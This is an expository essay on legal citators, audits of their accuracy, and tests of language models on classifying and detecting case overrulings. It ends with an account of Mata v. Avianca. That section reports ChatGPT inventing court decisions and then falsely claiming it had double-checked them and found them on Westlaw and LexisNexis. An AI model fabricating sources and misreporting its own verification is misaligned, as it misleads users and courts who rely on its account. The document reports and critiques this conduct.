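The early indexes included little direct history. In most states the only published decisions came from the highest court, so few of them could be reversed. That changed when states created intermediate appeal courts in the last quarter of the nineteenth century and published their decisions too.

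Direct history is usually easier to record, since an appeal court states whether it affirms or reverses the judgment. But an affirmed judgment is not always safe to cite. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* includes "affirmed on other grounds", which means that the appeal court upheld the result but disagreed with the reasoning. The winning party keeps the judgment, but the lower court's reasoning is weak authority for later cases. Shepard's therefore gives this phrase a yellow signal, although "affirmed" alone is green.

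### One decision with several points

A single opinion often decides several questions, and a later court may reject only one of the answers. The Supreme Court based *Quill*'s physical-presence rule for sales tax on the Constitution's commerce clause and held that the due process clause imposed no such requirement. When it overruled *Quill* in 2018, it rejected the commerce clause ruling and left the due process ruling alone. A lawyer can still cite *Quill* on due process, but a red symbol beside the case's name might discourage them from doing so.

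King and Leonard's small figures addressed this problem, but online citators took some time to solve it in their warning symbols. Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags* explains that a red flag means a case is no longer good law for at least one of its points. As Above the Law observed, a decision that an appeal court had thrown out completely used to get the same flag as one it had half upheld. Westlaw later added a red-striped flag for cases overruled in part. According to Legal Current's *Westlaw Precision Expanded KeyCite Functionality and a New Striped Flag*, users can go directly from the flag to the language about the overruled point. LexisNexis attaches signals to individual headnotes.

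Labels for single points of law also make long lists manageable. So many opinions cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools, that Ogden considered its full Shepard's list almost useless for finding similar cases. Filtering the list by headnote leaves a lawyer far less to read.

Linking citations to specific points in an opinion takes more editorial work and adds a new source of error. The publisher's staff decide how to divide an opinion into points, and an editor must then match each later citation to the right one. If a court wrote only "we decline to follow *Quill*", the editor would have to work out which part it meant.

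### When a court doesn't say "overruled"

*Plessy v. Ferguson* is among the most discredited decisions in American law. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. In *Brown*, the Court held that separate schools were inherently unequal and rejected any language in *Plessy* to the contrary. Yet Shepard's did not mark *Plessy* as overruled in 1993, when Ogden was writing.

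Shepard's editors were following a policy much like Linn's. In *Brown* the justices did not say they were overruling *Plessy*, and they limited their ruling to public education, while *Plessy* was about trains. In 1956 the Court upheld a judgment against bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama, but its brief order cited *Brown* and did not mention *Plessy*. An editor looking for the word "overruled" would not have found it in either decision.

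This policy is defensible because two editors can agree more easily on whether a word appears in an opinion than on whether two opinions conflict, and a wrong "overruled" label could lead lawyers to abandon a sound precedent. But the policy leaves out some of the information that lawyers most need. Lawyers were unlikely to be misled about *Plessy* because it is famous, but an obscure case in the same position would be much more dangerous. Ogden found that Shepard's had also not marked many of the cases that Justice William O. Douglas had listed as overruled.

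Shepard's editors now label a case "overruled" when a later court overruled it explicitly and "abrogated" when the later court displaced it without saying so. Both labels are red. If a court merely reports that an earlier decision had displaced the case, the label is "abrogated as stated in", which is orange. If the report comes from a concurring opinion, the signal is only blue.

Even with these categories, editors can disagree. In 1974, a federal appeals court accepted in *Brandenburger v. Thompson* that people who sued to enforce important public policies could recover their legal fees. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Alyeska Pipeline* in 1975. Later that year, a federal judge in Ohio listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had accepted the theory and noted that the Supreme Court had since disapproved it.

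Shepard's labelled the Ohio decision "questioned by", while KeyCite labelled it "disagreed with by". Kirschenfeld thought only the Shepard's label was accurate. The Ohio judge was reporting what a higher court had done and expressed no personal disagreement with *Brandenburger*.

### Cases that lose their foundation

The Ohio judge named *Brandenburger*, but the problem is harder when no later court mentions the case. Suppose case A takes its rule from case B, and years later case C overrules B without citing A, so the entry for A will not list C. A lawyer would discover the problem only by also checking the cases A relied on, and perhaps the cases those relied on.

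Westlaw introduced KeyCite Overruling Risk in 2018 to find such cases. *Westlaw Edge AI Features Demo* (2019) describes it as using machine learning to warn that an earlier decision may have implicitly undermined a point of law, even where no citation directly connects the two cases. An orange symbol appears beside the case, and Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* explains that brackets mark the paragraphs most at risk.

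Following the chain of citations is not enough. An opinion may cite an overruled case only as history and rest its own ruling on something else. Two opinions may also adopt the same rule without either citing the other. According to *Are You Sure You're Relying on the Most Accurate Law?*, a sponsored article in the ABA Journal, lawyers and researchers at Thomson Reuters trained the system to separate cases whose points were probably invalid from cases that discussed the same points but were still sound. It produced warnings on tens of thousands of cases. Each warning is a prediction about what a court would decide, so a lawyer still has to read the case and the decision that may have undermined it.

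Other companies are trying to close the same gap. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that in July 2026 the legal software company Filevine released an AI citator designed to detect when one opinion has overruled another without naming it.

### What a citator needs from the courts

Shepard's clerks depended on judges to name the cases their rulings displaced, and most citators still do. Judges usually name such a case, partly because the losing side has often relied on it and the judge has to explain why it doesn't control the outcome.

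Language models can do much of the editor's reading, but they may need the same starting point. The Free Law Project, the non-profit group behind CourtListener, is using them to build a free citator. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes the project's first test, which checked whether a model could recognise that one Supreme Court opinion had overruled another. The team combined 149 overruled decisions from a list on Congress.gov with randomly chosen decisions that had not been overruled, for a total of about 1,000.

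A program called Eyecite first located each reference to the earlier case. This is difficult because, after the first full citation, a judge may write only "*Miranda*", or "id.", which means the source just cited. The team then gave the model the six sentences before and after the reference and specified whether the passage came from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, since judges who write separately sometimes make clear what the majority left vague. The model with the best recall, now long superseded, caught more than 90% of the overrulings. But if an opinion never refers to the earlier case, Eyecite finds no reference and the model gets no passage to read. The group planned to complete and launch the citator in 2026, according to Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025).

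Legislatures create a similar gap when they change a court-made rule without naming any of the cases that established it. A citator may show nothing until someone litigates the question and a judge, applying the new statute, says that an old case no longer holds. The "questioned by" label covers such remarks.

The collection also has to be complete. A database needs only *Malcolm* itself to confirm that the case exists, but to confirm that no court has overruled it, the database needs every later decision from every court with the power to do so, and someone must have processed the newest ones.

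Even then, a case with no warning may be one that no court has mentioned for decades. The citator then has no recent decisions to list, so a lawyer who wants to rely on the case has to search for newer decisions on the same subject.

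## An audit of three citators and a test of language models on the same cases

A citator can also be wrong about opinions it does cover, because an editor may overlook a negative remark or give it the wrong label. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy*, an audit of how often this happens. At the time, Thomson Reuters advertised KeyCite as "the industry's most complete and accurate citator", and LexisNexis promised that lawyers who used Shepard's could "be sure". Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the audit for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, had told students and lawyers that failing to use a citator could lead to discipline or a malpractice claim.

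### What earlier comparisons measured

LLRX's *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* (1999) compared the coverage of the two services when KeyCite was two years old. Both listed unpublished decisions, which courts have not selected for the printed reporters, but Shepard's had added fewer citations to them. Two citators can therefore give different results for the same case simply because their databases contain different court opinions.

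The law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart found a much larger gap in 2013. Her team compared the later decisions that Shepard's and KeyCite listed for particular headnotes in 90 cases. Only 33% of the results overlapped. The team judged that 42% of Shepard's results were relevant and missing from KeyCite, and that 31% of KeyCite's results were relevant and missing from Shepard's. These figures appear in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). Filevine sells a competing citator, so it had good reason to collect research unfavorable to the older ones.

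Mart studied legal research, in which a lawyer looks for useful cases, and recommended using several sources. A missing case matters more when a lawyer is checking whether a precedent still stands, because the missing case may be the one that overruled it. Kirschenfeld had compared how accurately Shepard's and KeyCite described negative treatment. Hellyer believed his own study was the largest statistical comparison of citators for this kind of checking, and the first to include BCite, Bloomberg Law's citator.

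### How Hellyer judged the labels

Hellyer started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, published in January 1984. He looked up each one in all three citators and collected the later opinions that at least one citator had labelled negative. This produced 357 citing relationships, each pairing an earlier case with a later opinion that cites it. Most of the negative treatment was mild, since "distinguished by" counts as negative.

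He then read the later opinions and decided how each had treated the earlier case. Often more than one label would do. If a judge had both criticised and questioned a case, Hellyer accepted either. If a citator's label was wrong, he recorded the right one beside it, for example "not followed" in place of "criticized by". He corrected some labels to neutral because the later court had said nothing negative. He also marked relationships as ambiguous where reasonable experts might disagree. Other researchers later removed these and had 329 relationships left, which implies that 28 were ambiguous.

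Hellyer separated negative treatment that a citator had missed from treatment it had mislabelled. If a later court overruled a case, a citator that doesn't identify the negative treatment has missed it, while one that labels the decision "distinguished by" has mislabelled it. A lawyer who reads every opinion with a negative label can still correct the wrong label, but one who relies on the label, or on the coloured symbol that depends on it, may not.

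### A third of the treatments missed or mislabelled

All three citators gave a negative label in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They substantively agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40, or 11%.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which service is wrong, and false alarms caused some of the disagreement. By Hellyer's own reading, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds.

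The missed treatments were in unpublished opinions, and Hellyer acknowledged that those misses might trouble lawyers less. All three services had more difficulty interpreting opinions than finding them. His sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three, as Jotwell recounts. BCite did worst overall, but Hellyer found it harder to rank the services on the most serious errors because all three made some.

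He also found that one wrong label could lead to others. Many labels, such as "overruling recognized by", describe what a court reported about an earlier event. Suppose an editor records a Supreme Court overruling as "distinguished by", and a trial judge later mentions that the Supreme Court has rejected the case. An editor who checks the existing entry will find no overruling recorded, and may choose a milder label for the new opinion too. A lawyer would then see two mild labels that seem to confirm each other.

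### The objections

Hellyer sent his results to the three publishers before the article came out. They criticised the study, and he described and answered some of their criticisms in print. Any such audit depends on the auditor's own reading of the opinions, which is one reason to doubt it. Hellyer replied to sceptical readers that the citators also contradicted one another, on almost 90% of the negative labels he reviewed. He argued that if nobody could settle those conflicts objectively, the labels were only personal opinions. In a passage that Filevine quotes, he wrote that citators can't be both reliable and idiosyncratic.

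That choice is a little too stark, because a service could be reliable about overrulings, which courts usually announce, and still vary in how it separates "criticized" from "questioned". Hellyer himself accepted several labels for some opinions. But the four Supreme Court cases weaken this defence, since lawyers most need the label to be right when a case has been overruled. Hellyer also complained that none of the citators marked any treatment as ambiguous, and this is harder to answer. A lawyer who saw "criticized by" could not tell whether the editor had found the label obvious or had nearly chosen a different one.

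### What the sample leaves out

Hellyer's sample included a negative opinion only if at least one citator had labelled it negative, so it left out any that all three missed. The true rate of missed treatment is therefore probably higher than he measured. For example, suppose a citator got 100 of 300 known negative treatments wrong, and all three services missed another 30. The audit would show an error rate of 33%, but the real rate would be 130 out of 330, or 39%. Opinions that undermine a precedent without naming it are especially likely to be missing from the sample.

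The rates also count errors in individual treatments, while a lawyer usually cares about the case as a whole. Hellyer's 73 decisions had an average of almost five negative relationships. A citator could miss one of the five and still show the right warning symbol because it had caught a more serious one. It could also label four correctly and miss the only overruling. The one-third figure therefore doesn't show how often the symbol beside a case's name is wrong.

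All 73 decisions came from one court in one month, and they had more than thirty years to attract later comments. Recent decisions have had less time, and editors have labelled them with newer software. The services may have improved since 2018, but a comparison published by LexisNexis cannot show whether they have.

### Counting coloured symbols

In June 2026, LexisNexis searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" in cases from 2004 to 2024. It took the first 1,000 results that were also on Lexis and counted the symbols beside them. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) reports that Shepard's had a symbol on 98.7% of the cases and KeyCite had one on 22.7%.

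| Symbol | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Orange | 0.8% | not listed |
| Yellow | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Green | 24.5% | not used |
| Blue | 47.6% | not used |
| None | 1.3% | 77.3% |

Most of the difference comes from green and blue symbols, which may help a lawyer decide what to read first but aren't warnings. Shepard's gave 266 cases a red, orange or yellow symbol, and KeyCite gave 227 cases one. The count also has no category for KeyCite's striped red flag or its orange overruling-risk symbol, both of which Westlaw introduced before 2026.

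LexisNexis did not report whether any of the symbols were right. It pointed out that the two services gave red symbols at nearly the same rate, but the 26 from one and the 24 from the other might be on mostly different cases. In Hellyer's audit, services with similar overall error rates often disagreed about individual opinions. To measure accuracy, someone would have to read the later opinions, as he did, and also check some of the cases with no warning.

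Sellers of newer citators make untested claims too. According to LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024), the legal AI start-up Paxton said its citator overcame the failings of the established ones.

### Language models on Hellyer's cases

Hellyer shared his data, and two computer scientists, Demir and Canbaz (2026), used his judgements as the answer key for a test of AI. In *Validate Your Authority*, they asked four language models how a later opinion had treated an earlier case. They left out 28 of the 357 relationships as ambiguous. They tested the models on 239 of the remaining 329, because they could not find the later opinion on CourtListener for the others.

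The answer key follows Hellyer's notes. Where he had corrected a citator, his correction was the only right answer. Otherwise, any label he had marked as acceptable was right, so 46 of the 239 relationships had more than one right answer. A model had to choose one label for each relationship and scored a point if that label was right.

The researchers scored the models on the detailed labels that citators use, sixteen of which were negative, and on five broad ones. One broad label, "Invalidated", covers overruling, reversal and a later court's recognition that a case was overruled or abrogated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed ones, with 67.7%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

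The scores look less impressive when compared with giving the most common answer every time. Of the 239 relationships, 156 had "limited or distinguished" as a right answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. On the detailed labels, always answering "distinguished by" would have scored about 55%. Qwen3, a smaller model that anyone can download, did no better, scoring between 53% and 55%.

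Readers can reconstruct Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from the precision and recall that Demir and Canbaz published. Recall is the share of relationships with a given label that the model labeled correctly. Precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct.

| Broad label | Relationships with this label | Found by the model | Wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 124 | 7 |
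| Criticized or questioned | 49 | 27 | 7 |
| Invalidated | 30 | 21 | 4 |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 12 | 22 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The model failed to choose "invalidated" for nine of the 30 relationships where it applied. Some of the nine may have had a second acceptable label, but any real mistakes among them could lead a lawyer to rely on an invalidated precedent. The model also recognised only half of the ten neutral citations. Demir and Canbaz thought this might be because four of the five options were negative.

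GPT-5-mini did worse on the rarer detailed labels. It correctly identified two of the six relationships labelled "overruled" and four of the 36 labelled "criticized by". It never correctly chose "questioned by", "reversed by" or "abrogation recognized by", which together had 15 examples. Some of these errors hardly matter, because few lawyers would act differently on "criticized" and "questioned", but mislabelling a reversal is more serious.

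To allow for this, the researchers also measured the size of each error. They ranked the broad labels from 1 for neutral to 5 for invalidated, and took the distance between the model's answer and the right one. Calling an overruled case "criticized" is a one-point error, while calling it "neutral" is a four-point error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error was 0.39 points. This low average is encouraging, but it could still include a few four-point errors among many correct answers about distinguished cases.

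One of the mistakes shows why the task was hard. In *In re Hatfield*, a bankruptcy court refused to follow *In re Matthews*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision, and wrote that the *Matthews* rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". Hellyer labeled this treatment "not followed", which Demir and Canbaz had grouped under "limited or distinguished". The model classified it as "criticized or questioned". They considered both answers defensible.

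The other mistake was a real misreading. A court had rejected a claimant's overbroad interpretation of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself. Verma also found that authorities that another case had distinguished or criticised were difficult test items for software that checks whether a citation supports a claim.

### Why 79% does not beat two-thirds

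Shepard's and KeyCite, which got about two-thirds of the negative relationships right, had a harder task than the model that scored 79.1%. Their publishers had to collect millions of opinions, notice each citation and decide what it meant, and Hellyer counted an opinion that they missed as an error. Demir and Canbaz gave the models the right opinion and the name of the earlier case, so the models could not miss an opinion.

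Demir and Canbaz give conflicting accounts of what the models were given to read. In one place, they write that each model received only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. In another, they write that it received the full opinion, which averaged about 7,300 tokens (the short fragments of text that a model reads). If the paragraphs were picked out beforehand, the models didn't have to find the relevant passage themselves, which would have made the task much easier.

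The test set also differed in that it left out the ambiguous relationships and 90 opinions that CourtListener did not have or could not match to a citation. Some of those opinions had only LexisNexis numbers, which suggests that they were unpublished, and it was in unpublished opinions that the citators had missed treatment. Finally, a score on five broad labels does not count confusions between detailed labels that fall under the same broad one.

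A fairer comparison would score each citator's original labels on the same 239 relationships, with the same five categories. Even then, we would learn little about how often a model would wrongly flag the ordinary citations that make up most of a case's list, because every relationship in Hellyer's data had at least one negative label from a citator.

### Finding an overruling in a long opinion

Earlier tests had concentrated on overruling, the most serious treatment. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that had overruled earlier ones. They used 236 pairs of cases in which a majority of the justices had explicitly stated the overruling. The median opinion was 17,607 words long.

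The researchers first asked each model to name the case or cases that the opinion had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 173 right (73%) and GPT-5 got 168 (71%). The other three models each got a third or fewer right. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case, and some models named only one. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two earlier decisions about evidence of a crime's effect on victims, but one model named only *South Carolina v. Gathers*. When asked about *Garland v. Washington*, from 1914, another model named a case that the Court did not decide until 1925.

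The models did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 was right for 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but only six of the 17 (35%) from 1810 to 1881. Seventeen is a small sample, but any citator that relied on a model would have to process opinions this old.

Next, the researchers gave the models both case names and asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "true". GPT-5 gave it 178 times and answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 100 times and answered "unknown" 131 times. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered "false" every time.

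The results do not quite establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models relied on simple logic about dates and did not understand the legal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had named the overruled case unaided in 173 opinions, so it is unlikely to have understood fewer of them once the researchers gave it the name. It may have been reluctant to answer "true", and the researchers suggest that most of the models set their threshold for certainty too high. Because each question had the same right answer every time, a program that always answered "true" would have scored 100% on one question and zero on the other. A better test would mix real overrulings with cases that the opinion discussed but did not overrule.

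The Free Law Project's citator test did include such a mix. Its best model, given only the sentences around each reference, identified a larger share of the overrulings than any model Zhang and colleagues tested. The two tests used different questions and cases, but the results suggest that finding the passage first may help.

Older software is much weaker at this. *CaseFacts* (2026), a set of legal claims for testing fact-checking systems, includes claims from cases that later decisions overruled. To find these claims, its developers first tried a standard entailment model, a small program trained to tell whether one sentence contradicts another. Its output was too poor to use, so they switched to a language model.

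### Checking against an incomplete record

A developer trying to improve on a citator might give a language model both the opinions and the citator's entry. The model could then catch treatment that the editors missed, but it might also repeat the entry without checking it against the opinions.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with newer models, using technical standards instead of court cases. The researchers chose RFCs, the numbered documents that set out how the internet works, because an official index records when one replaces another. The models had to check answers to questions about a particular date, each citing an RFC. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the summaries that said one had replaced the other.

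With a correct line from the index, the models caught nearly every citation to a replaced document, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as still in force. This is how many of those 24 each model caught:

| Model | From the documents alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
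| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with the record than without it. The number of catches also fell when the researchers changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Those false alarms always involved two documents with nearly identical titles, so the models may have been treating a similar title as evidence of replacement.

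These numbers would not carry over to law, because court opinions don't have such convenient titles and a court may reject only one point in a long decision. But a citator entry with no warning is much like the line "no replacement recorded". A model that accepted it would approve the same cases that the editors had failed to flag. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model judge the opinions first and then compare its answer with the citator's entry.

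## Mata v. Avianca and the invented case that entered the legal databases

Citators track how courts have treated real decisions. In early 2023, in the case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz relied on decisions that no court had written. The text of one of them later appeared in the databases lawyers use to look up real cases. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in Manhattan who heard the case, set out what Schwartz and a colleague had done.

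### What Schwartz asked ChatGPT

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit.

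Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's account with Fastcase, a legal database, had limited access to federal cases. He found no support for the argument there. He had heard of ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it produced an argument without any cases. When he then told it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", it "complied by making them up", in Castel's words.

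A database search with no matches returns an empty list, but a language model can always write another case. The one that Schwartz relied on most was this:

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

ChatGPT gave Schwartz only excerpts. He knew he could find a reported decision on free websites by typing in its citation, and he testified that he looked for the full text of *Varghese* and "couldn't find it". It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the first filing or only before a later one. Either way, the search correctly turned up nothing, but he explained this away by supposing that the case might be unpublished, even though its citation placed it in a printed reporter. He had found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, which may have made the missing ones easier to excuse.

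Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for style but did not open any of the cases it cited. He would also have caught the error if he had looked up *Varghese*.

### Copies of decisions that did not exist

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The few they had found did not support the claims Mata's lawyers made about them. Castel also searched for the missing cases without success, then ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.

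On 25 April LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions. Schwartz had compiled them, and ChatGPT had invented six of the eight. LoDuca wrote that the texts might be incomplete because they came from an "online database" that he did not name.

These copies could have passed a careless check of wording or support. The text of *Varghese* discusses exactly the point that Mata's lawyers needed, and their quotations might have matched it, but the same chatbot had written both. A copy is good evidence only if it comes from the court or from a publisher that obtained it there.

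In an *Order to Show Cause* (2023), Castel reported that he had asked the Eleventh Circuit about the case, and that its clerk had found no case since 2010 with a party named Varghese. The docket number on the copy belonged to another case. Page 1339 of volume 925 falls inside a decision by a different appeals court, so the citation failed the identity check as well.

Reading *Varghese* would also have raised doubts. It begins as a claim over a man's death, turns into a complaint by a passenger who was denied boarding, and stops without a conclusion. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

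One of Castel's clues that *Varghese* was invented was weaker than it looked. The copy listed Patrick Higginbotham, a Fifth Circuit judge, among the Eleventh Circuit judges. But Jennifer Walker Elrod, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, pointed out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) that Higginbotham sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit.

*Varghese* cited other cases in turn, and Castel checked those too. Between them they fail each of the first four checks:

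| Citation in *Varghese* | What Castel found | First failed check |
|---|---|---|
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean*, 772 F.3d 1278 | The page is in the middle of another case, which begins on page 1269 | Existence |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | A different case, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, begins on that page | Identity |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | The case is real but does not contain the quoted words | Wording |
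| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 | The case is real but concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, not bankruptcy | Support |

Two of the other false citations are partly real. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 U.S. 217, but *Varghese* cites a case of that name at 516 F.3d 1237. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but *Varghese* gives 330 B.R. 466. In both citations, the name and volume number match a real case, but the reporter, page, court and year do not. One would expect this kind of mistake from a program that predicts a citation piece by piece.

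The check for standing would not have helped. No later court had criticised *Varghese*, because no court had decided it.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for a source, it apologised for the confusion, claimed to have found the case "upon double-checking", and said it was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It said the other cases were real too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, reproduces the exchange.

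ChatGPT had not looked anything up. It generated the reassurance by predicting text, as it had the citation, and the case was already treated as real earlier in the conversation, so its answer added almost no evidence that the case existed. A useful check needs a source that can show the model is wrong, such as a list of decisions that someone else compiled. Schwartz could have checked whether the case existed by testing ChatGPT's claim that it was in Westlaw and LexisNexis. A chatbot connected to a case database can run the search itself, but the evidence is then the record it finds, which the user can open.

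These answers probably didn't mislead Schwartz. He implied in May that they had, but in June he said that he had asked only after Castel's order to show cause, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith.

### What Castel ordered

After a hearing in June, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had sworn to documents without asking any questions about them. He had also obtained extra time by claiming to be on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away. Schwartz had strong reasons to think *Varghese* did not exist and had avoided confirming it. He had told the court that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, although it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

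On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send the opinion to Mata and to every judge whom the fake decisions named as an author. He wrote that lawyers may properly use a reliable AI tool, and that the record would look "quite different" if these lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April.

Castel also worried that someone might later defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it was real, or that a fake decision might be cited again by accident. The second had already happened when the lawyers representing Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage filed a brief whose list of authorities included three of the invented cases. They noticed the mistake and corrected it themselves.

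### *Varghese* enters Westlaw and Lexis

Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to the opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite or quote it as legal authority. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a librarian's first-hand account of how Westlaw and Lexis presented the opinion. Both services added the full text of *Varghese* and turned the citations inside it into links, although many of those cases were invented too.

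While the text was there, a lawyer who searched for a sentence from *Varghese* could have found it in a federal court's opinion. The watermark was little protection, because a program that extracts the words from a page can easily omit it. The problem also affects people who check citations by hand. Tredwell, the librarian who traces missing cases for lawyers, treats several references to a case as proof that it exists, but that test becomes less reliable once judges and commentators discuss a famous fake by name.

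Within a few days, both services replaced the text with a picture of the fake decision and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what ChatGPT had written, but they could not search its words or click its citations. A picture is a weaker barrier now because many AI systems can read text in images.

### Warning notices and a new signal

Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above any decision that discusses suspected false citations. They leave those citations in the text, because they are part of the court's record, but try not to link them to anything.

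Westlaw has changed the wording of its notice about unreliable citations. A copy of a February order, the U.S. Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *In re Snowflake* (2026), has a notice about references that "are incorrect or do not actually exist". By June, Westlaw was calling them "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and adding that they were not attributable to the court. The UNC librarian noticed the change because an alert that searched for the old wording had stopped working. A citation checker that relied on the same words would have failed too, so software needs a fixed code in the notice, alongside the sentence for human readers.

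In June 2026 Lexis began to introduce a new Shepard's symbol, a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. Unlike the treatment signals, it concerns the citations inside a decision, so a sound decision like *Mata* can have the warning. Lexis also plans to take readers to the first suspected citation and show which of four errors it contains:

| Planned category | Failed check |
|---|---|
| A fictional citation | Existence |
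| A fictional case name with the citation of an unrelated real case | Identity |
| A fictional quotation from a real case | Wording |
| A fictional holding attributed to a real case | Support |

There is no category for standing, presumably because an overruled case is real and the ordinary signals already cover it.

On 5 June 2026 the librarian counted the decisions that each service had marked:

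| Service | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The two services may hold different decisions, or their editors may have applied the notice differently. Neither total measures how many false citations lawyers and litigants have filed. One decision may discuss a dozen, and the totals omit any false citation that nobody caught or that the court did not mention.

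### Links that follow the number

Both services have sometimes linked an invented case to the real case with the same number. If this happened to *Holliday*, the link would open *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in the same year. Anyone who checked only that the link worked would think the citation was sound.

Ordinary typing errors cause the same fault. Practice Source's *AI & primary materials* reposts an example from Mary Matuszak, a librarian at a New York district attorney's office. A judge criticising citation errors cited *Hidrofiltros de Mexico v. Rexair* at 335 F.3d 927, but the case is in volume 355. Lexis still linked the citation, but to *United States v. Riley*, which includes page 927 of volume 335. A working link therefore does not prove that a citation is right. Lexis also left some real cases unlinked because their citations used another company's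 numbers.

A publisher could compare the case names before it creates a link. That would have stopped the link to *Riley*, but it would also block some correct links, since a case like *Malcolm* has more than one name. And a mismatch wouldn't show whether the case was invented or the writer had mistyped a number. In *Fletcher*, for example, Elrod cites page 151 of *Mata*, a real case that begins on page 443. Lexis plans to withhold links only from cases suspected of being invented, so someone has to identify those first.

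The Panel found that a self-represented litigant in the *Snowflake* case had misrepresented five real decisions and apparently invented two more. Westlaw kept its links to the five real decisions and did not link the other two. Such links are useful when only the quotation is false, because a reader can open the decision and see that the quotation is missing.

### Keeping a record of a false citation

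Deleting a false text would prevent people from citing it, but it would also hide what happened. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order that mentioned parties who were not in the lawsuit and declarations that did not exist. He removed it from the court's public record because he thought a flawed opinion would confuse readers, and left a note that a new order had replaced it. The state attorney general's office asked for both versions to be available to keep the record complete, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Senator Chuck Grassley made a similar request.

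Deleting a decision also doesn't help anyone who has already cited it. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a decision on the same day as Wingate. Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT to research it. Before the withdrawal, shareholders in another lawsuit had cited the decision as persuasive authority, according to commentary reposted by Xira. A reader who follows their citation needs to find the decision marked as withdrawn, because an empty result would make it look invented.

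A database could similarly respond to a search for the full *Varghese* citation with a link to *Mata* and a notice that a court had found the case to be fake. The invented case would have no page of its own and no list of citing decisions. The warning would have to apply to the name and number together, because page 1339 belongs to a real decision and *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* is a real 2008 case.

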